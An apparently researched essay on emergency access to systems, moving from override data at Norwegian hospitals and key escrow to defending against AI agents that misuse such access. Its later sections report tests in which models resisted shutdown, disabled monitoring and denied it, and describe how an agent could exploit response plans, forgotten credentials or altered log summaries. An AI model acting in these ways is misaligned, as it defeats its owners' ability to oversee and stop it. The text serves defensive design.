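Many hospitals let staff override the limits on access to patient records and log every override, which makes hospitals a good place to measure routine use of emergency access. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that medical care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis.

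Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's record system. So many staff used the access-control overrides, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log could not be audited for misuse, partly because it was too big and partly because many of the reasons staff gave were stock phrases or uninformative.

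Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, reports that Rostad later counted one month of overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway. There were two kinds of override. A general exception covered legitimate work that the access rules did not provide for. Emergency access was for real emergencies and normally had stricter safeguards, such as retyping a password and repeating the request for each part of the record. The last row of the table is based on an assumed five minutes for an auditor to review each use.

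| | General exception | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in one month | 54,096 | 67 |
| Share of all record views | 17% | about 0.02% |
| Time to review every use | 4,508 hours | 5.6 hours |

Hystad gives the emergency share as 0.07%, but that doesn't match the total of about 318,000 views implied by the 17% figure, so the table uses the implied total. One auditor could review a month of emergency accesses in a day, while reviewing the general exceptions would take about 30 people working full-time. In a simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a large hospital could not audit all its overrides, and checking even a few per cent would be a very big job.

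Most of the 54,096 overrides were probably ordinary work rather than abuse, but when staff override by habit, abuse is hard to see. According to a study that Hystad describes, staff at Rikshospitalet in Oslo used overrides for about 15% of the documents they opened, and a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half called the override irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it.

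Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found much the same at four hospital trusts in 2014. According to its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, staff could enter any word or character as the reason for access. All four trusts had written procedures for routinely checking the logs, but none did so systematically on its own initiative. They made few checks, mostly at patients' request. Riksrevisjonen thought it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust would discover staff snooping.

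Software can narrow the search for improper record views to a manageable number of cases. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which a program scored about 7.3 million record views by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. However, nobody knows how many improper views got a low score.

A more lasting remedy is to reduce the need for overrides. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log pointed to access that staff should have had as part of their normal access. But hospitals can also widen normal access too far. Hystad reports that Sørlandet Hospital gave staff wider normal access than it had wanted, partly because they found frequent overrides cumbersome. The number of overrides can then fall without any gain in privacy, just as a company's emergency account would rarely be used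 if every engineer were an administrator.

Routine use also makes theft harder to notice. If engineers use an emergency account 200 times a year and a thief uses it once, the thief causes one of the 201 alarms. If the engineers use it only four times, the thief causes one of five.

### Limiting what an override discloses

A hospital override often gives access to much more than the emergency requires. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes an override that opens only the relevant part of a patient's record.

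1. The clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically, and attaches devices that measure such things as heart rate and blood oxygen.
2. A program applies fixed rules to the readings to work out what the emergency is, for example a stroke.
3. The program looks up which categories of record are relevant to that emergency.
4. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed token, which is tied to that clinician, that patient and those categories, and expires after a set time.
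5. The record system releases only the matching parts of the record and logs the use of the token.

Muslim and Grégoire simulated six emergencies. The system released between 35 items (for low blood sugar) and 110 items (for trauma) from a record of 500, so it withheld 78% to 93%. It withheld 85% to 96% of a record of 1,000 items.

These figures measure privacy, not safety, since a system that withheld everything would score 100%. The records were synthetic, and no clinician tested whether the released part was enough to treat a patient. If a patient's readings match none of the listed emergencies, the rules as written release nothing, so a real hospital would need a fallback. The design also relies on a trustworthy central record system to enforce the limits, as Muslim and Grégoire acknowledge, so an intruder who controlled that system could ignore the token.

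The idea still applies to other kinds of company, provided that the program enforcing the limits runs outside the compromised system. An alarm about an agent could produce a two-hour token that lets a responder stop that agent and read its logs, but not open the customer database. Someone who stole the token or got it by deception would gain much less than they would from a full administrator account.

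### Stolen credentials and invented emergencies

A stolen emergency credential usually shows up as a login that sets off the alarm when nobody has declared an emergency or signed the key out of the safe. After every alarm, the owners should compare the login record with the safe's sign-out record and telephone whoever last had the key. The login record alone may show the wrong person's name. In two of the four trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined, staff had borrowed one another's user names and passwords.

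An alarm limits the damage only if somebody acts on it in time, and intruders as fast as Storm-2949 may finish before anyone answers the phone. Some safes have a time lock for this reason, and an emergency account could have one too. The account could stop agents immediately but wait 15 minutes before creating an administrator, so that anyone who received the alarm had time to object. An intruder might object to a genuine request, so an objection should lead to a call-back rather than an automatic refusal. If a $20 million loss built up evenly over 13 hours, a 15-minute delay would cost about $385,000, but much less if the responders had already stopped the agent.

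Someone who invents an emergency doesn't need to steal access, because the owners grant it. At the Norwegian hospitals, employees had to give a reason, but typing a single character was enough. At a company, an intruder may pose as an administrator who has lost her credentials, as the callers who deceived help desks did. An intruder may also cause a real emergency in order to be let in, so confirming that something is wrong is not enough to justify granting access. A typical warning sign is that the person who reports the problem also asks for access rights, and for more of them than the repair requires.

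The owners can remove most of the reward by never giving someone new rights merely for reporting an emergency. Anyone may report one, and the engineer on duty may stop the system, but somebody else decides who receives further rights, after checking the fault with a tool that the person who reported it can't alter. Muslim and Grégoire's design uses the patient's readings as a similar check. A small company with only one person awake at three in the morning could give that person a short list of rights that expire at nine, when a colleague can review how they were used.

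### False stop orders

A false stop order could come from a resentful employee, an extortionist or a competitor. The sign of a false order is that the system has stopped and nobody can find the event that was supposed to justify it. If each stop costs $200,000, one false order a week would cost the company about $10 million a year.

A false stop order does more damage when other systems depend on the one it stops. Perez gives the example of a railway, where halting one train affects others across the network. A false order to stop a company's login service would stop most of the company's other work. Owners can let anyone pause a single agent but accept an order to stop a shared service only from a named person whose identity they have checked.

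False alarms can also make owners less willing to stop anything. In the earlier example of a company with about 500 false alarms a year, 1.8% of all alarms were real, and stopping for every alarm was financially worthwhile if at least 1% were real. An attacker who added another 500 false alarms would halve the share of real ones to about 0.9%. Stopping every time would then lose money, and the company might reasonably start ignoring alarms just before a real attack. The company should count alarms separately by source, so that a flood of false alarms from one source doesn't make it distrust the others.

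Requiring two approvals for every stop would prevent many false stops, but it would also delay genuine ones, which may help an attacker more than a false stop would. It is safer to prepare a check that lets two people restart a healthy system within minutes of a false stop. Agents also need protection from false orders, because one agent shut down for a stranger who was using its owner's name.

### The argument from key escrow

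All the defences described so far leave emergency access in place. Some critics argue that any such access is a permanent weakness, an argument that goes back to a 1990s dispute over encryption.

In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave investigators a way to listen. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves when investigators had legal authority. Keeping a key with a third party is called key escrow. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. The government later abandoned the plan.

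Two decades later, officials again asked for access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Bellovin and Schneier, replied with three main arguments in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015).

- Well-designed systems delete the keys to old messages, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's. A system that must let investigators in has to keep some key that still works.
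- Extra access makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. The access feature is also hard to test, because few people use it and they do so in secret.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a target. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network for the authorities to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

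All three arguments apply to some extent to a company's emergency account. Its credential has to keep working for years, its exemptions complicate the login rules, and it can open almost everything. Bistolfi and colleagues make a similar case against all permanent rights, which people rarely check when nobody uses them. They mention a mistake at Toyota that left data open to the public for nearly a decade.

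The usual reply is that an owner's recovery route differs from access for a third party. Investigators want to enter without the owner's knowledge, so an alarm on every use would defeat their purpose, whereas owners want that alarm. Owners can also replace the key whenever they like, keep it offline, and accept an hour's delay in fetching it. They decide for themselves whether protection against lockouts is worth the risk of theft, and they bear much of the loss if they are wrong.

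An emergency account can do more harm than good if one organisation holds the credentials for many companies. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of an emergency that would cost it $10 million without an emergency account, and a 0.5% chance that somebody steals the credential and does $20 million of damage. On average, the account saves $500,000 a year and theft costs $100,000, so the account is worth having. Now suppose one organisation keeps the credentials of 1,000 such companies, and a single theft would expose them all. Thieves could threaten $20 billion of damage, so they would try much harder to steal the credentials. If the chance of theft rose to 3% a year, the average cost to each company would be $600,000, more than the account saves.

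The reply is therefore sound for a company that keeps its own key in its own safe. It is weaker for the many companies that rely on a cloud provider to let them back in, because the provider's support staff can then get into thousands of customers' systems. It also assumes that the system's owner is the one who would be harmed by misuse. A hospital owns its record system, but the records are about its patients. To a patient, a hospital override is access by a third party, and patients at the four Norwegian trusts would rarely have learned of it unless they asked.

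A good purpose does not make emergency access more secure. An intruder who finds the key can use it, whoever it was meant for. Unlike secret access, emergency access that the owner knows about can have precautions such as alarms, but an owner who never checks them loses most of that advantage.

### What changes when the misuser is an AI agent

Unlike people, earlier machines did not try to get round rules. Perez argues that an AI agent can work against the means of stopping it and corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. In controlled tests he reviews, models interfered with shutdown mechanisms, and some disabled their monitoring and then denied it.

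These tests put models in artificial dilemmas, and Perez cautions that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in practice. In a study based on realistic, harmless tasks, resisting shutdown was among the least common problems, at about 16%. He thinks a more common failure is drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it has done something it shouldn't. An agent that misuses emergency access may therefore just be trying to finish a task that the normal rules prevent, like a busy nurse. But it differs from the nurse in four ways that matter to defenders.

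An AI agent may have read the response plan. Companies often keep such plans on internal websites and give agents access to those sites so the agents can answer questions. The agent could then know who is alerted, how long the company waits for an answer, and which measurement triggers a stop. Even an agent that isn't trying to escape might treat the threshold as one more limit to work within.

An AI agent may hold credentials of its own. Programs log in to other programs through accounts called machine identities, and an agent may have several. Riksrevisjonen found hospital employees with access they didn't know they had. An agent that lists its own permissions will find any that its owners have forgotten, including a right to request or approve emergency access.

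An AI agent acts faster than people can review. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. A weekly meeting to review emergency logins works for a few human engineers, but an agent could do all its damage between two meetings.

Companies use AI models to summarise logs so that staff don't have to read the raw entries in the middle of the night. If the agent under suspicion writes the summary, or can alter what the summarising model reads, the approvers may see a harmless fault and a reasonable request for access, as they would on an altered approval page. A model that has not been compromised can cause the same mistake by leaving a crucial log entry out of its summary.

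### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency rights for machine identities | An agent giving itself access | Some automatic repairs have to wait for a person |
| Plans and logs stored out of reach | An agent preparing for the response or altering the record | Staff must keep separate copies up to date |
| An alarm on every use | Theft and routine use | Some people hesitate to use the access when they should |
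| Automatic expiry | Rights that outlast the emergency | Access may end in the middle of a repair |
| Narrow scope | The gain from any misuse | The responder may lack something essential |
| Approval from original evidence | A misleading summary | A skilled person has to spend time on it |

The ban on emergency rights has to cover approving and renewing them as well as using them. Telling the agent not to use them is not enough. In one experiment that Perez cites, models resisted shutdown more often when the command to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. He points out that a model's output has an effect only through the program that runs the model, and that program's credentials can be revoked whatever the model produces. Owners can make an exception for a simple script that restarts a failed server at night, if the script can do only that and no agent can edit it.

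A response plan should still work if the agent has read it, because the owners can't be sure that it hasn't. Secrecy is most useful for the details that would help the agent most, such as telephone numbers, code lists and exact thresholds. The general procedure can stay where staff will find it. The system should send logs, as it produces them, to a separate service where the agent's credentials, and preferably those of its administrators, can't be used to change or delete them.

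Alarms and logs can also deter people with a legitimate need for access. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show they had read it. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading information they needed for their work. An engineer who expects to be interrogated after every use of the emergency account may try something slower first. The reviewer should begin by asking what the engineer needed, and the company's promise not to punish stops made in good faith should also cover these logins.

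Emergency access has to be limited to one person, as well as in time and scope. At one of the trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined, one employee's override opened a patient's record to other staff for 24 hours, including staff not involved in the treatment. The time limit worked, but access should have been restricted to the employee who used the override. In a company, a responder's emergency rights should not pass to the agents and scripts that run under the responder's account.

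An approver can work from original evidence without reading all 17,600 log entries. A model can find the few that matter, as long as the approver then opens those entries in the separate log and reads the exact command he is about to approve. A second model from another supplier, on a machine the suspected agent can't reach, can look for anything the first left out. Checking five entries at two minutes each would take ten minutes.

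### Letting automation stop systems but not unlock them

An agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. At a rate of $20 million over 13 hours, ten minutes costs about $256,000, and many attacks would be faster. People are also unreliable supervisors. Perez describes research showing that they defer to a machine when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He also cites a review of 41 human oversight policies, which concluded that they rely on checks people can't perform. On this view, putting a person in charge of emergency access mainly provides someone to blame.

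This is a good argument for letting machines stop things. Perez notes that some aircraft already have certified systems that can take control from the crew, and that the safest arrangement is sometimes for a machine to stop itself and only then call a person. It is a much weaker argument for letting machines grant access, because checking costs far less once the agent has stopped. If downtime costs $5,000 an hour, ten minutes of checking then costs about $830 instead of $256,000.

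Mistakenly granting access can also cost far more than mistakenly stopping a system. Suppose an automatic system decides wrongly 1% of the time, a mistaken stop costs $200,000 and a mistaken grant of access costs $20 million. The average cost of mistakes is then $2,000 for each decision to stop and $200,000 for each decision to unlock. An agent that learned how to fool the system would make it fail far more than 1% of the time. The agent would gain the access it lacked if it triggered an unlock, but usually only an interruption if it triggered a stop.

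The division works only if stop orders can't be used to open access or hide activity. Stopping a firewall or a permission check lets people in, and stopping the monitoring system keeps the owners from seeing what is happening. A workable test is that after the order nobody can do anything they couldn't do before, and the owners can still see at least as much. Pausing an agent or revoking a token passes this test, but switching off an alarm because it is too noisy fails it, so that should need the same human approval as a new administrator account.

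Some stops pass this test but are still dangerous because people depend on the system. For a power station or a hospital's records, the automatic action should cut off the agent and leave the service running, or switch to a simpler system that the agent has never controlled. If neither is possible, a person has to decide whether to stop the system, even though that will be slower.

Hospitals are also the main exception to the rule that unlocking can wait. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't spend ten minutes looking for a second approver, because the delay may harm the patient. The hospital has to accept her word that she needs access, and can protect the patient's privacy only by limiting what she sees and checking her access afterwards. It can check all 67 emergency accesses in a month, but not 54,096 general exceptions.
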